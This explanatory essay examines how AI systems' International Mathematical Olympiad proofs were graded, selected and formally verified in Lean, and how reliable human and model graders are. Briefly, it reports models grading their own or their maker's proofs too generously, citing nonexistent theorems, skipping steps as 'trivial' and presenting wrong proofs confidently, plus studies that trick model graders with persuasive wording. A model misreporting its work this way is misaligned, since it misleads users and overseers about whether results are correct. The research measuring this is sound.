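Google disclosed that it gave Gemini access to a selected collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and added general hints about approaching IMO problems to the model's instructions. If the hints were as general as Google said, they resemble the coaching that contestants receive before the exam. A hint about one particular problem would be much more serious, because finding the right approach is often most of the work. The announcement doesn't reproduce the hints, so readers can't check how general they were.

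### Myers's protocol

Several of these disputes would not have arisen under the protocol Myers had proposed in June, in which the coordinators who mark the students' work also mark the AI's, and the system itself selects what to submit. Those coordinators would have the marking scheme and remember how they had handled cases it didn't cover, such as the stray f(2) = 8. A former medallist with a copy of the scheme wouldn't know about those decisions, and a coordinator from another problem would know little more.

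Myers would let a system submit more than one attempt at a problem, as long as the total length stayed within what a human contestant might write. Buzzard's version was stricter, allowing exactly one solution per problem. The length limit stops a system from submitting every idea it has and leaving the marker to find the part that works. Partial credit creates an incentive to do this, because a script that tries ten approaches has ten chances to include an idea on the marking scheme.

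By Google's account, its entry met or nearly met the condition about coordinators, depending on which ones marked it. OpenAI's did not, and Myers doubted that any of the 91 coordinators in Australia had assessed its proofs. Neither company published enough to show whether its system had chosen its own submissions.

An official entry at the next IMO showed that leaving the choice to the system is quite practical. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from NVIDIA that generates, checks and revises proofs in ordinary language. It starts with 384 attempts at each problem and can add 192 in each of up to seven further rounds, for a maximum of 1,728. It then narrows these to at most three finalists. Three versions of the model each score every finalist 16 times on the IMO's scale of 0 to 7, and the system submits the proof with the highest average,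 or the shorter one if there is a tie. Official IMO graders then marked one submission per problem.

The researchers later ran the search past the deadline and got a better attempt at Problem 6. Independent mathematicians gave it 4 points out of 7 without access to the official marking scheme. Moshkov and colleagues therefore report the grade as unofficial and leave it out of the system's contest score. OpenAI could have described its 35 points in 2025 in much the same way, as an independent assessment made without the IMO's scheme, which would have made a less striking headline but would not have made the proofs any less correct.

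### The best of a hundred

Who picks the script matters, even though the system wrote all of them, because choosing a correct proof from a large pile is itself a mathematical task, and often a hard one. Suppose a system writes 100 proofs of a problem, of which five are correct. If it submits one at random, it has a 5% chance of full marks, but a mathematician who reads all 100 and picks a correct one raises that chance to 100%.

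Now suppose the system checks its own proofs and accepts four of the five correct ones, but also about five of the 95 wrong ones. If it submits one of these nine at random, its chance of submitting a correct proof is 4 in 9, or about 44%. This is a fair measure of the whole system, because a user who knew no mathematics would have the same chance of getting a correct proof from it. Having the mathematician choose the proof raises the score to 100%, but that relies on a skill the system lacks.

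Choosing the best of several attempts can greatly raise a total score. A system that solves each of the six problems half the time, and gets nothing otherwise, would average 21 points with one attempt at each. If an expert could pick the best of five independent attempts, the system would fail a problem only when all five were wrong, which happens one time in 32. Its average would rise to almost 41 points without any improvement in the model.

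NVIDIA's results suggest that a system's choice does differ from an expert's. The system scored its own proofs at about 32 points in total, but the official graders gave them 30. The whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6, where the system had overrated its proofs. A system that can't reliably recognize a wrong proof will sometimes submit one, and under Myers's rule that counts against it.

Terence Tao, a Fields medallist who won an IMO gold medal as a boy, made a similar point in a post that appears in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*. He imagined a team leader who changes the format of the contest, for example by letting the six students work on the same problem together, steering them away from dead ends, or collecting a solution from each and submitting only the best. The students would still write every word, but with some of these changes a team that might not reach bronze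 under normal conditions could reliably reach gold. Tao declined to comment on any self-reported result whose methods the company had not disclosed before the contest, and he stressed that he had no single result in mind.

Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, applied the comparison even to systems that choose which of their own solutions to submit. She wrote in Scientific American that models often generate several solutions and grade them to find the strongest, which is like letting several students work separately and then meet to decide whose solution to hand in. Students allowed to do this would probably score higher too. Her objection goes further than Myers's, because his protocol makes a score a fair measure of the system but doesn't make 1,728 attempts equivalent to one contestant's work.

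The commentary that reproduces Tao's post accepts his objections but gives them less weight. Its author argues that an AI can also run many processes in parallel in ordinary use, so a test that allows this still measures something useful, and that nearly all high school students would score zero even with most of the advantages on Tao's list. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the proofs are unimpressive because of how the companies obtained them. It is a weaker defense of the medal claims, because a medal compares a contestant with particular people under particular rules. The author also concedes that the details matter when comparing one model with another.

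One item on Tao's list is that the leader can withdraw the team if no student produces a satisfactory solution, without anyone knowing that it took part. Buzzard had worried about this before the contest, because nobody knew which companies would try the problems and keep quiet about a poor score. Students at the IMO itself can't withdraw this way after a bad day. If ten companies each have a modest chance of reaching gold and only the lucky ones announce it, the published results will be better than the typical system's.

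### What a Lean proof would have changed

If both companies had submitted Lean proofs of agreed statements, the argument about marking schemes would largely have disappeared. In the bonza problem, a solver who offered the function with f(2) = 8 would have to prove that it satisfies the definition for all a and b. The proof would fail at a = b = 2, and Lean's kernel would reject it until the solver changed the value. Nobody would have to decide whether the slip was worth one point or four, so grading would not require a confidential document or agreement among three medallists.

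If the proofs had been formal, OpenAI could have announced its result an hour after the ceremony, and a sceptic at Google could have confirmed the proofs by machine that evening, once someone had reviewed the formal statements and the answers.

If anything, selection would have been less visible with Lean. The kernel can pick out a correct proof from a million failures, so a company needs no mathematician to choose the best attempt, and the system can easily meet Myers's condition that it make its own choice. But the file that passes looks the same whether it was the first attempt or the millionth, so a reader who wants to know how often the system succeeds still has to ask the company how many attempts it made.

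The same goes for computing power and other test conditions. In April 2025, the research institute Epoch AI found that OpenAI's o3 model answered about 10% of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics. TechRepublic points out that OpenAI had claimed more than 25% the previous December. A program can check FrontierMath's answers, so lenient grading is unlikely to explain the gap. The two tests may have differed in model version, selection of problems or computing budget.

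A Lean file also would not have shown whether a person had supplied a key idea. Neither company reported any help with a particular problem, and there is no published evidence of any.

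## What did the Lean entries at IMO 2025 settle without graders, and what did they leave open?

Two other developers attempted the 2025 problems in Lean. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, entered Seed-Prover, and the start-up Harmonic ran a system called Aristotle. Seed-Prover solved four problems by the deadline and a fifth a few days later, and ByteDance reported a score of 30. Harmonic reported five solutions, which would be worth 35 points. Lean could confirm most of these proofs, but it could not have produced the score of 30, because two of those points were for an unfinished solution.

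### How the two systems worked

Seed-Prover writes a whole proof, runs it through Lean and revises it using the error messages, whereas AlphaProof built its proofs one tactic at a time. According to ByteDance's paper, *Seed-Prover* (2025), the system first states lemmas, smaller theorems that serve as steps towards the main one. Lean can check each lemma separately, so the system can keep and reuse the ones it has proved. For the hardest problems, it starts with about 5,000 conjectures and tries to prove or disprove each of them. After some days it has several thousand proved facts, and it uses a few hundred of the best in its attempts at the main theorem. Problems 3 and 4 needed this method and took three days each, while Problem 5 took one day with a lighter method.

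Aristotle is closer to AlphaProof. Harmonic's paper, *Aristotle* (2025), describes a search over tactics guided by a model with more than 200 billion parameters. Another part of the system writes a proof in ordinary language, splits it into lemmas and translates those into Lean for the search to prove. If the search fails to prove some of them, the system revises the list and tries again.

Problem 4 shows how translating a proof into Lean can catch errors. The problem concerns infinite sequences in which each number is the sum of the three largest proper divisors of the one before. In one informal draft, Aristotle claimed that once a term is smaller than the previous one, the sequence becomes strictly decreasing, and that an infinite sequence of positive integers can do this only if it eventually becomes constant. But a strictly decreasing sequence never becomes constant, and a single drop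 doesn't guarantee another. Aristotle had confused several meanings of "decreasing", but it kept the main idea and repaired the argument while formalizing it. A coordinator grading the draft would have had to decide whether to deduct a point for the confusion.

### Statements, answers and time

| | Seed-Prover | Aristotle |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the Lean statements | Human experts | Harmonic's team, by hand |
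| Who proposed the answers | Seed1.6-Thinking, a language model | A language model with programming tools |
| Geometry (Problem 2) | Seed-Geometry, outside Lean | A solver based on the Yuclid engine, outside Lean |
| Time | Three days, then four more for Problem 1 | Not reported |
| Complete solutions | Four by July 18, five by July 23 | Five by July 28 |
| Score | 30, confirmed with the IMO according to ByteDance | No official score |

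In *Harmonic* (Meiburg, 2025), a discussion thread among Lean users, Joseph Myers asked whether Aristotle had worked in easy mode, where the prover is given the answer, because Harmonic's published files had the answers already written into the statements. Harmonic's chief executive, Tudor Achim, replied that a separate system had proposed each answer and that the prover had received it without any reasoning. The prover therefore worked in easy mode, although the two systems together did not. At Myers's request, Achim also posted the statement of Problem 6, which Aristotle had failed to solve, with the answer still blank.

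The mathematician Emily Riehl then asked whether the separate system had written the complete statement files or only the answers, and how long both stages had taken. Nobody from Harmonic answered her in the thread. Harmonic later answered the first question in its paper, explaining that people had translated the statements, but its account of the contest gives no running time. Neither developer reported how many answers its language model had proposed or how the right one was found. For AlphaProof, the prover itself had eliminated the wrong guesses. If a person had done this for Seed-Prover or Aristotle, it would have been a real contribution to the solution.

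### Checking the files again

ByteDance Seed's code repository, *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), has Lean proofs of Problems 1, 3, 4 and 5, which anyone can rerun because they compile under Lean 4.14.0. For Problem 2, it has only a PDF in ordinary language. The Seed-Geometry engine found that proof within two seconds of receiving a human-written version of the problem, but readers have to follow the proof themselves or trust the engine.

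Harmonic's files were harder to check than they looked. Martin Dvořák, a Lean user, reported in Meiburg's thread that everything compiled on his computer. But Bhavik Mehta noticed that the usual build command didn't check any of the solutions, because the project's main file didn't import them. Mehta also found that the theorems in the statement files didn't match those in the solution files, though he didn't say whether the differences affected the mathematics.

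Another argument was about `native_decide`, the tactic that adds the result of a calculation as an axiom. Harmonic's *Aristotle Achieves Gold Medal-Level Performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad* said that the proofs "critically did not require human checking" and that Lean had verified them down to foundational axioms. Dvořák found that the proof of Problem 3 and both of Harmonic's proofs of Problem 4 relied on the extra axiom. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, had reviewed these steps by hand and thought they were correct. But two of them caused an internal error when run, and the proof relied on the default value Lean returns after such an error.

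The errors probably came from how Harmonic stated Problem 4. Its version picks numbers out of a list with an operation that returns a default value if the list has no entry at that position. Myers's version adds up the first few entries of the list, which avoids the difficulty. A shared statement could have saved the reviewers some of this work.

The calculations were trivial. Alex Meiburg, who started the thread and worked on the proofs, listed them all. The one in Problem 3 checks that the exponent of 2 in 8 is 3, and one in Problem 4 checks that the set {1, 2, 3} has at least three elements. The kernel could easily have done the second, but not the first as written, because Mathlib defines the exponent by a kind of recursion that the kernel doesn't evaluate. Someone would have had to prove that fact another way.

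Myers argued that a proof is an informal solution if any part of it, however small, needs manual review. He said the same of geometry solutions that take some facts from a diagram, including AlphaGeometry's in 2024. By this standard, only two of Aristotle's five solutions, those to Problems 1 and 5, were formally verified. Niels Voss, another Lean user, would have accepted the proofs if replacing `native_decide` took only negligible editing. Achim said that Harmonic could switch the tactic off with little loss of performance but saw no need to.

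Since 8 is 2³, this dispute gives little reason to doubt that Aristotle solved the problems. But it undermines the claim that the proofs needed no human checking, because Morrison had to check part of them.

### An official version that nobody used

The IMO came fairly close to providing official Lean statements. Kevin Buzzard wrote in Jiang's thread that he had suggested providing them to the organizers well before the contest but received no reply. A post by Noam Brown, quoted by a reader in another thread, *gdm claims gold medal* (Thaman, 2025), said that the Lean versions OpenAI turned down would have been available immediately after the competition.

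Myers gave the organizers' side in Meiburg's thread. At the start of the IMO, the Chief Coordinator asked him about providing Lean versions, but a few days later the organizers concluded that all the AI companies wanted the problems only in English. ByteDance, which took part by invitation, then had the English text translated into Lean. Achim said there were no official Lean statements because there was no official AI competition, and suggested that the IMO organize this the following year.

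ByteDance was using Lean 4.14.0, so its team might also have had to adapt Myers's unofficial statements before using them. Myers had made sure that they compiled under Lean 4.21.0 and a newer version, and he thought that a system needing anything older was failing at practical usability.

A shared text would have made the two results easier to compare, but ByteDance's 30 points and Harmonic's 35 would still not have been comparable. According to *Seed-Prover*, ByteDance's score counts only what the system had finished by July 18, the IMO committee's submission deadline. ByteDance also had a complete proof of Problem 1 when it announced its result on July 23, so both developers had five solutions by the time Harmonic announced its own result five days later. Without Aristotle's running time, there is no way to tell which system was faster or which used less computing power.

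### Two points for an unfinished proof

A reader in Thaman's thread recalls that the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposal for an AI to win a gold medal, originally called for formal statements and formal proofs "to remove ambiguity about the scoring rules". Under such rules, a solution earns seven points if Lean accepts it and none otherwise, so Seed-Prover's four complete solutions would have earned 28 points.

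The other two points came from Problem 1. ByteDance Seed (2025), the company's announcement, gives the scores for the six problems as 2, 7, 7, 7, 7 and 0. Problem 1 asks how many "sunny" lines there can be in a set of lines that covers certain points. A line is sunny if it avoids three given directions. The answer is 0, 1 or 3. During the contest Seed-Prover found only the correct construction, presumably examples with these numbers of sunny lines. It had not proved that every other number is impossible, which is most of the problem. The complete proof took four more days and was 4,000 lines of Lean long. According to the repository, the IMO did not score it.

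Someone therefore decided that the construction was worth two points. ByteDance says that the IMO certified the 30 points and that the company confirmed the score with the IMO committee before publishing it. In an English PDF of the announcement, ByteDance Seed (2025) also thanks the committee for help with grading. Neither version names the graders or explains what they read, which could have been Lean code, a prose description or just a set of lines.

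Some coordinators would doubt that the grading was official. *IMO 2025*, by a volunteer coordinator, objects in general to claims of official grading, and *a brief perspective from an imo coordinator* says that no formal agreements or regulations governed AI participation. But the July 18 deadline suggests that ByteDance, at least, had some arrangement with the organizers. People acting for the IMO probably did award the two points, although outsiders can't tell how closely they followed the usual procedure.

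Readers can rerun a complete Lean proof, but they can't recheck the two points given for Problem 1. Another marker might have given one point or three, and without the marking scheme, readers can't tell which score was right.

If the organizers had split Problem 1 into two theorems, as formal-imo does with some problems, the kernel could have checked the one about the construction, but a person would still have had to decide how many points it deserved.

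Counting proved lemmas wouldn't measure progress either, because ByteDance's Seed-Prover can prove thousands of true statements about a problem without getting much closer to a solution. It chooses the useful ones based on how hard each lemma was to prove, how long its proof is, and how relevant a language model judges it to be. So even a Lean prover relies partly on a language model's judgment to assess how much progress it has made.

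### The point AlphaProof didn't get

Partial credit also matters for the 2024 result of AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, which scored 28 points when gold required 29. In June 2025, Ralph Furman wrote in Jiang's thread that he would "morally" consider this a gold medal, arguing that any student who solved Problems 1, 2, 4 and 6 would definitely get at least one point on the other two.

Myers replied that such points are hard to earn because coordinators are good at refusing them. He added that the most obvious ideas on Problems 3 and 6 may earn no points.

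The two problems without a solution in 2024 were 3 and 5, and the second part of his reply covers only Problem 3. Partial credit was easier to earn on Problem 5, about Turbo the snail. According to Chen's blog vEnhance, one way to earn a single point was to find a monster that Turbo can get around on either side. A student strong enough to solve Problem 6 would have had a good chance of finding that idea.

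The six British students in 2026 had 14 scores of 3 or less, six of them zeros. If a student has a 6 in 14 chance of scoring zero on each of two unsolved problems, independently, the chance of scoring zero on both is (6/14)², or about 18%. Furman's student would then get at least one point about four times out of five. This is a rough estimate from a small sample of another year's problems, but it suggests that "probably" would have been a better word than "definitely".

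Students earn partial credit by writing down ideas they can't finish, but Google DeepMind reported only complete proofs for AlphaProof. Its language model had found the right answer to Problem 5, but neither of the two marking items that mattered for most scripts gave credit for the answer alone. AlphaProof may have proved something useful about the problem during its search, but no public evidence shows that it did. Furman's argument is a good reason to think that 28 points without partial credit reflect more ability than 28 points with it, but not a reason to award the missing point.

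### What all-or-nothing scoring does to a medal

If every solution earns seven points or none, the total is always a multiple of seven, so an entry that needs 29 points must score at least 35.

| Gold boundary | Complete proofs needed without partial credit | What can be enough with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| 28 (hypothetical) | 4 | 4 solutions |
| 29 (2024 and 2026) | 5 | 4 solutions and 1 point |
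| 30 (hypothetical) | 5 | 4 solutions and 2 points |
| 35 (2025) | 5 | 5 solutions |

A Lean entry earns either seven points or none on each problem, so it needs five complete proofs to reach any gold boundary from 29 to 35. In 2024 the boundary was 29, which a student could reach with four solutions and one more point, so gold was considerably harder for a Lean entry. In 2025 the boundary was 35, so the lack of partial credit did not raise the score a Lean entry needed.

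Seed-Prover's 30 points would have been enough for gold in 2024, but only because they included two points from a human marker. It had completed four problems by the deadline, the same number as AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 the year before. Its total fell short of the 2025 gold boundary, but a complete proof of Problem 1 by July 18 would have raised it to 35, enough for gold.

Small gaps affect the score even more. Five prose solutions that each lose a point for a minor slip total 30, but the total would be 0 if the same slips remained in the Lean versions. A system that repairs them before submitting gets the full 35, and nobody can deduct a point for a passage that is hard to follow.

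In December 2025, ByteDance reported that a new version of its system had proved the first five problems in Lean within 16.5 hours, for a score of 35 out of 42 (ByteDance Seed, *Seed Prover 1.5*, 2025). This time the company needed no grader, since all five proofs were complete. But the problems had been public for five months, and 16.5 hours is still almost twice as long as the students had for all six.

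## How reliable are graders of olympiad proofs, and does presentation sway them?

Expert graders are fairly reliable, but they make mistakes that a proof checker would not. When two experts independently marked about 500 proofs written by language models, they disagreed about whether the proof was correct in roughly one in ten cases. Language models used as graders have improved greatly since early 2025, although many are still too generous. There is much less evidence on whether a well-written proof gets a higher mark than it deserves.

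### Two experts and one proof

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,062 proofs that six language models wrote for 1,010 competition problems. Thirteen judges, who had competed at the IMO or reached the last stage of their country's selection for it, labelled the proofs correct or incorrect. About a tenth of the proofs went to two judges, who agreed 90.4% of the time.

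This agreement rate gives an estimate of how often a single judge is wrong. Suppose each judge errs with probability p, independently of the other. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

(1 − p)² + p² = 0.904,

which gives p ≈ 5%.

The effect of a 5% error rate depends on how many of the proofs are wrong. In the corpus, OpenAI's o4-mini solved almost 20% of the problems from IMO shortlists. Of 1,000 such proofs, about 200 would be correct and 800 wrong. A judge who errs 5% of the time would accept 190 of the correct ones and 40 of the wrong ones, so about one in six accepted proofs would be wrong. If a second judge with the same error rate also had to accept each proof, and the two made independent mistakes, only two of the wrong proofs would be accepted.

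Judges' mistakes are probably not independent, because an error that is hard for one judge to spot is hard for others too. When two judges both miss an error, they count as agreeing, so the true error rate may be higher than 5%. One of the judges, who coordinated the project, reviewed the disagreements and found that most arose because one judge had overlooked an error, which clearer instructions could not have prevented.

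The judges also worked under different conditions from IMO coordinators. They had too many problems to spend hours on each, although they could abstain, and for most of the project they had o4-mini's list of possible flaws in each proof. A coordinator works on one problem for days and then has to defend each score to a team leader. Coordinators therefore probably make fewer mistakes, but there seems to be no published error rate for them.

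### Marking the 2025 olympiads

Two smaller projects used the IMO's scale of 0 to 7. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), with four attempts at each problem. Four experts marked the attempts, two for each problem. They wrote their own marking schemes, because the USAMO doesn't publish any, and practised on three problems from the previous year. The best model averaged 12.6 points out of 42, and seven of the eleven averaged 2 points or less.

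*MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) used a similar procedure for the 2025 IMO. Two judges independently marked each anonymized solution and explained their scores. Each of the six models wrote 32 proofs for every solution it submitted and chose one through a knockout tournament that it judged itself. GPT-5 came first with 16 points (38%), three short of bronze. Google's and OpenAI's unreleased systems had each scored 35 on the same problems.

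Grading errors are unlikely to explain a gap of 19 points, especially since GPT-5's score is an average over four sets of solutions and two judges. But small differences between models could easily come from the marking. Epoch AI's *We Didn't Learn Much from the IMO* cites MathArena's view that Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions to two of the easier problems weren't far from full marks and had relatively minor logical flaws. A stricter or more lenient marking scheme could have changed Gemini's total by several points, even if the judges missed nothing.

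Averaging also hides disagreements that would have to be settled at the IMO. If one judge gives 2 points and the other gives 4, MathArena can record a 3, whereas an IMO coordinator and a leader have to agree on a score. Neither project's description of its marking includes a rate of agreement between judges.

### Missed errors and disputed points

The Open Proof Corpus has no partial credit, so its 5% error rate doesn't cover disputes about what an incomplete solution is worth. The best evidence on such disputes comes from IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 solutions with human scores. Luong, Hwang and colleagues built it at Google DeepMind to test model graders, and describe it in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025). They sorted the scores into four categories: correct (7 points), almost correct (4 to 6), partial (1 to 3) and incorrect (0). A model receives only the problem and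 the solution, and has to name the solution's category.

Three models took both this test and the one in the Open Proof Corpus:

| Model grader | Correct or incorrect? (Open Proof Corpus) | Which of four categories? (IMO-GradingBench) |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 83.1% | 54.0% |
| o4-mini | 83.8% | 47.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4% | 44.3% |

A grader that called every proof incorrect would score 64% on the first test, and random guessing would score about 25% on the second. The two tests use different solutions, so the columns are not strictly comparable. IMO-GradingBench also has about equal numbers of solutions in each category, so about half are neither fully correct nor worthless. Still, the drop suggests that deciding how much credit a flawed solution deserves is considerably harder than deciding whether a proof works.

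It is less clear how much of the drop comes from the models' errors. Luong and colleagues write that human scores are usually consistent, but that judging whether a claim has enough justification is partly subjective. They don't report how often two experts would choose the same category. If experts agreed only 80% of the time, we couldn't expect any model to match an expert's choice much more often than that.

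In one of their examples, a human grader and a model grader found the same flaw but treated it differently. A geometry solution relied on a lemma that was false as stated because it left out the condition that a certain segment has a fixed slope. With the condition added, the lemma was easy to prove and the rest of the solution was essentially sound, so the human grader gave it 6 points. The model grader rejected the whole solution. Lean would have rejected it too, but the author could have added the condition and submitted a proof worth 7.

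Another example is a missed error in a solution that showed A ≥ B and A ≥ C, then concluded that B ≥ C. This doesn't follow, for example when A = 5, B = 1 and C = 3, but the mistake is easy to overlook among fourth roots and products of four variables. Luong and colleagues call such errors "specious" and report that their model grader often misses them.

### Good averages, unreliable single scores

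The same grader appears much more reliable when its scores are averaged. Luong and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a reference solution and a marking guide for each problem, then compared its average score for each of 14 public models with the human average. The correlation was 0.96 on the easier problems and 0.93 on the harder ones. Across 170 of Google's internal systems, the correlation was 0.87.

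Averaging over 30 problems cancels out many individual mistakes. A correlation is also unaffected by uniform generosity, since a grader who gave every system ten extra points would still rank them perfectly. Such a grader can help a developer see which version of a system is better, but is much less useful for deciding whether a system has reached a gold boundary or whether one particular proof is right.

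A grader's reliability also depends on the task. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with people on 98.9% of 800 solutions when it only had to decide whether the final answer matched the official one. Comparing two short expressions is much easier than following a long argument, so the model grader that Rute suggested for answers in Lean would probably be far more reliable than one that had to read whole proofs.

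### How model graders have improved

In early 2025, models were very unreliable graders of olympiad proofs. Petrov and colleagues asked three models to grade USAMO solutions, giving them the marking scheme and a correct solution for each problem. Human judges gave o3-mini's solutions an average of 0.9 points out of 42, but o3-mini gave itself 19.5. The newer o4-mini came closer to the judges' scores overall, but it favoured solutions by OpenAI's models. It gave o1-pro 12.8 points, while the judges gave it 1.2.

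A few months later, GPT-5 agreed with the human labels on 89.3% of 292 test proofs from the Open Proof Corpus, or 90.8% when it judged each proof five times and the majority decided. Two human judges agree about as often. Some of the disagreements must be the human judge's mistakes, so if the mistakes are independent, GPT-5's error rate was about 6% with one judgment and 5% with the majority of five. Giving it a correct solution to the problem made almost no difference.

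Most models were worse at judging their own proofs than other models' proofs. For example, o3 judged only 76.9% of its own correctly. This is a problem for any system that chooses which of its own proofs to submit, since it is most likely to miss the errors it tends to make.

Some model graders were still more lenient than human experts in 2026. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on university-level proofs. Llama 4 Maverick, the most lenient model it highlights, passed 90.2% of the proofs, while the experts passed 67.7%.

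The results for the 2026 USAMO were better. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), an update on the MathArena project, describes grading by a panel of three models, whose scores people then reviewed. The table shows the share of points that each grader gave to proofs by the same three models.

| Grader | GPT-5.4's proofs | Gemini 3.1 Pro's proofs | Claude Opus 4.6's proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, reviewing the panel's scores | 95.2% | 74.4% | 47.0% |
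| Panel of three models | 95.2% | 73.8% | 46.4% |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 95.8% | 74.4% | 47.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 95.8% | 80.4% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 95.2% | 85.7% | 66.1% |

All the graders agreed about GPT-5.4's proofs, nearly all of which were correct. They disagreed about the weaker solutions. Gemini gave Claude's solutions eight more points out of 42 than the reviewers did. As models write more proofs that are correct, model graders may therefore appear to improve only because they have fewer errors to find. GPT-5.5 later scored 98% on the same problems.

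The close match between the panel and the reviewers may also overstate the panel's accuracy, because the reviewers could read its explanations before deciding. On the two geometry problems, where many solutions had pages of algebra, the reviewers assumed that the panel had found every error. Any error that all three models missed would have gone unpenalized in the final scores.

Many of the remaining disagreements came from the marking schemes. A language model had drafted these from reference solutions, and people had to revise most of them substantially, for example because a draft excluded small variations of a valid approach. Even after these revisions, small wording problems often misled the graders. Chen's group had similar trouble at the IMO, where their scheme did not cover some of the students' mistakes.

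### Wrong proofs that read well

Students who can't solve a problem usually know it, and their scripts tend to show it, but wrong solutions by language models rarely include an admission of failure. Of more than 1,700 wrong solutions in the Open Proof Corpus, only 114 included a statement that the model couldn't solve the problem, and o3 wrote all but five of those. A grader therefore can't take a confident conclusion as a sign that the proof is complete.

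Models have other habits that can mislead a grader. Petrov and colleagues found that o3-mini often skipped essential steps by calling them "trivial". Gemini 2.5 Pro cited theorems that do not seem to exist, and all four of its attempts at Problem 6 cited works the judges could not find. A busy grader might accept a plausible citation, but Lean gives an error if a proof uses a theorem that isn't in its library.

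The problem persisted in the spring of 2026. One test in *Beyond Benchmarks* asked models to prove statements from recent mathematics papers that had been changed to make them false. GPT-5.5 scored 72%, mostly by noticing that something was wrong or admitting that it had no proof. No other model scored above 38%, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored less than 5%.

### Does style change the score?

Graders may take points off a correct proof because they can't follow the writing, which is partly fair, since an olympiad solution has to convince a reader. They may also give a wrong proof extra points because it reads well, which is an error.

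The scores from the 2025 USAMO give little sign that good writing fooled the human judges. The judges found the solutions by o3-mini and o1-pro clear and logical, but gave them only 0.9 and 1.2 points respectively. QwQ, whose solutions were often chaotic, also got 1.2. But the three models made different mathematical mistakes, so the comparison can't show what each would have scored in another style.

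Petrov and colleagues suggest that model graders may have given messy solutions lower scores. The grader o3-mini gave Grok 3 and Flash-Thinking lower scores than it gave the other models, possibly because they presented several solutions at once or in a confusing order. But it gave QwQ the highest score, even though the human judges had found QwQ's solutions hardly readable. The researchers' explanation is that QwQ's attempts were often simpler. Both explanations are guesses, and together they could account for almost any pattern of scores.

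The 2025 IMO provides a hint in the other direction. One of MathArena's judges looked through some of the proofs that the models had rejected in their tournaments and thought a few were more coherent than the winners but had more mistakes. In those cases at least, the model had not just picked the proof that read best.

Other researchers have tested model graders on solutions altered to sway them. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) added persuasive phrases to mathematical solutions, such as a claim that 93% of people agree with the answer. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), Ospanov, Feng and colleagues had a model repeatedly criticize and revise wrong proofs to make them more deceptive.

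No controlled study appears to have tested how style affects human graders of olympiad proofs. Researchers could run a fairly simple one by writing correct and flawed proofs in both polished and rough versions, without changing the mathematics, and assigning the versions to graders at random. The MathArena team already has much of what it would need, because it had a model rewrite every USAMO 2026 proof in a standard format before grading. It did this to reduce bias among the model graders, not to measure it.

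Graders may also react to knowing that a machine wrote a proof. MathArena entered models in two university contests in 2025, the Putnam and Hungary's Miklós Schweitzer competition. The Putnam graders knew which solutions came from AI, but not which model wrote each one. The Schweitzer organizers did not tell their graders that any solutions came from AI. The contests had different problems and graders, so comparing their scores would not show whether this knowledge affected the grading.

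### Three styles of winning proof

The best-known olympiad proofs by AI differ widely in style. The IMO's graders called Google's 2025 solutions clear and mostly easy to follow. OpenAI's left out so much of the connecting explanation that some readers thought the score depended on how charitable the grader was.

The equal scores could mean that style made no difference, or that OpenAI's graders were more forgiving than coordinators would have been. Different people marked the two sets, so the scores alone don't show which explanation is right. An independent group could mark both sets without being told which company each came from, although the styles are so distinctive that many graders would probably guess.

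AlphaProof's 2024 proofs are stranger than either. Its solution to Problem 2 starts with an induction on the number 12. Induction normally proves a claim for every natural number, by proving it for 0 and then showing that if it holds for one number, it also holds for the next. The number 12 has nothing to do with Problem 2, so the induction achieves nothing. The same trick works on the small theorem about even numbers:

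```lean
theorem double_is_even (n : ℕ) : Even (n + n) := by
  induction (12 : ℕ)
  · exact ⟨n, rfl⟩
  · assumption
```

The induction creates two goals, and both are the original theorem, because 12 doesn't appear in the theorem. The first still needs the whole proof. In the second, Lean provides the theorem itself as the induction hypothesis, so the tactic `assumption` proves it immediately.

If a student began this way, a coordinator might spend several minutes looking for the purpose of the induction. A coordinator who was already unsure about the script might read the rest with more suspicion. Lean's kernel accepted AlphaProof's proof despite the pointless step, and the proof still received seven points.

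### Correct but hard to learn from

AlphaProof's training did not discourage such steps, because it rewarded any proof that Lean accepted, whether or not a person could understand it.

Lean code is also hard to read on the page because it mostly lists instructions. The goals those instructions act on appear only when someone steps through the file in Lean. In AlphaProof's proof of the 2020 inequality, for example, a single call to `nlinarith` replaces the final calculation. A reader can confirm that the step works without learning how the terms combine or why anyone would have thought of it.

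This is why Lean experts added comments to the published proofs. The comments let mathematicians who don't use Lean see the main ideas, and help Lean users tell the important steps from the accidental ones. Lean ignores comments when it checks a proof, so it would accept the file even if an explanation were wrong.

Judging a contest only requires knowing whether a solution is correct, but teachers and researchers usually want to know why a result is true and whether the idea would work elsewhere. A proof that nobody understands is much less useful to them, even if it is certain to be valid. Writing in ordinary language doesn't guarantee a good explanation either. The human judges of the 2026 USAMO found GPT-5.4's proofs the easiest to follow, while Qwen3.5's often left out important details and GLM 5's had long paragraphs that were hard to read.

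Someone could also write a prose explanation of a Lean proof, or ask a language model to write one. A mistake in the explanation could confuse readers, but it would not cast doubt on the theorem, because they could still check the original Lean file.

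## What did IMO 2026 show, when both kinds of entry reached full marks?

In July 2026, several AI systems scored 42 out of 42 on that year's IMO problems. Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores for entries made under contest rules. Anthropic reported 42 points for its new model, Claude Opus 5, in its own test. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, tried the problems on four systems and said all of them scored 42. One of the four was Axiom Math's prover, which writes proofs in Lean. Only seven of the 666 students had a perfect score, and a gold medal required 29 points.

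### Marks from the organisers

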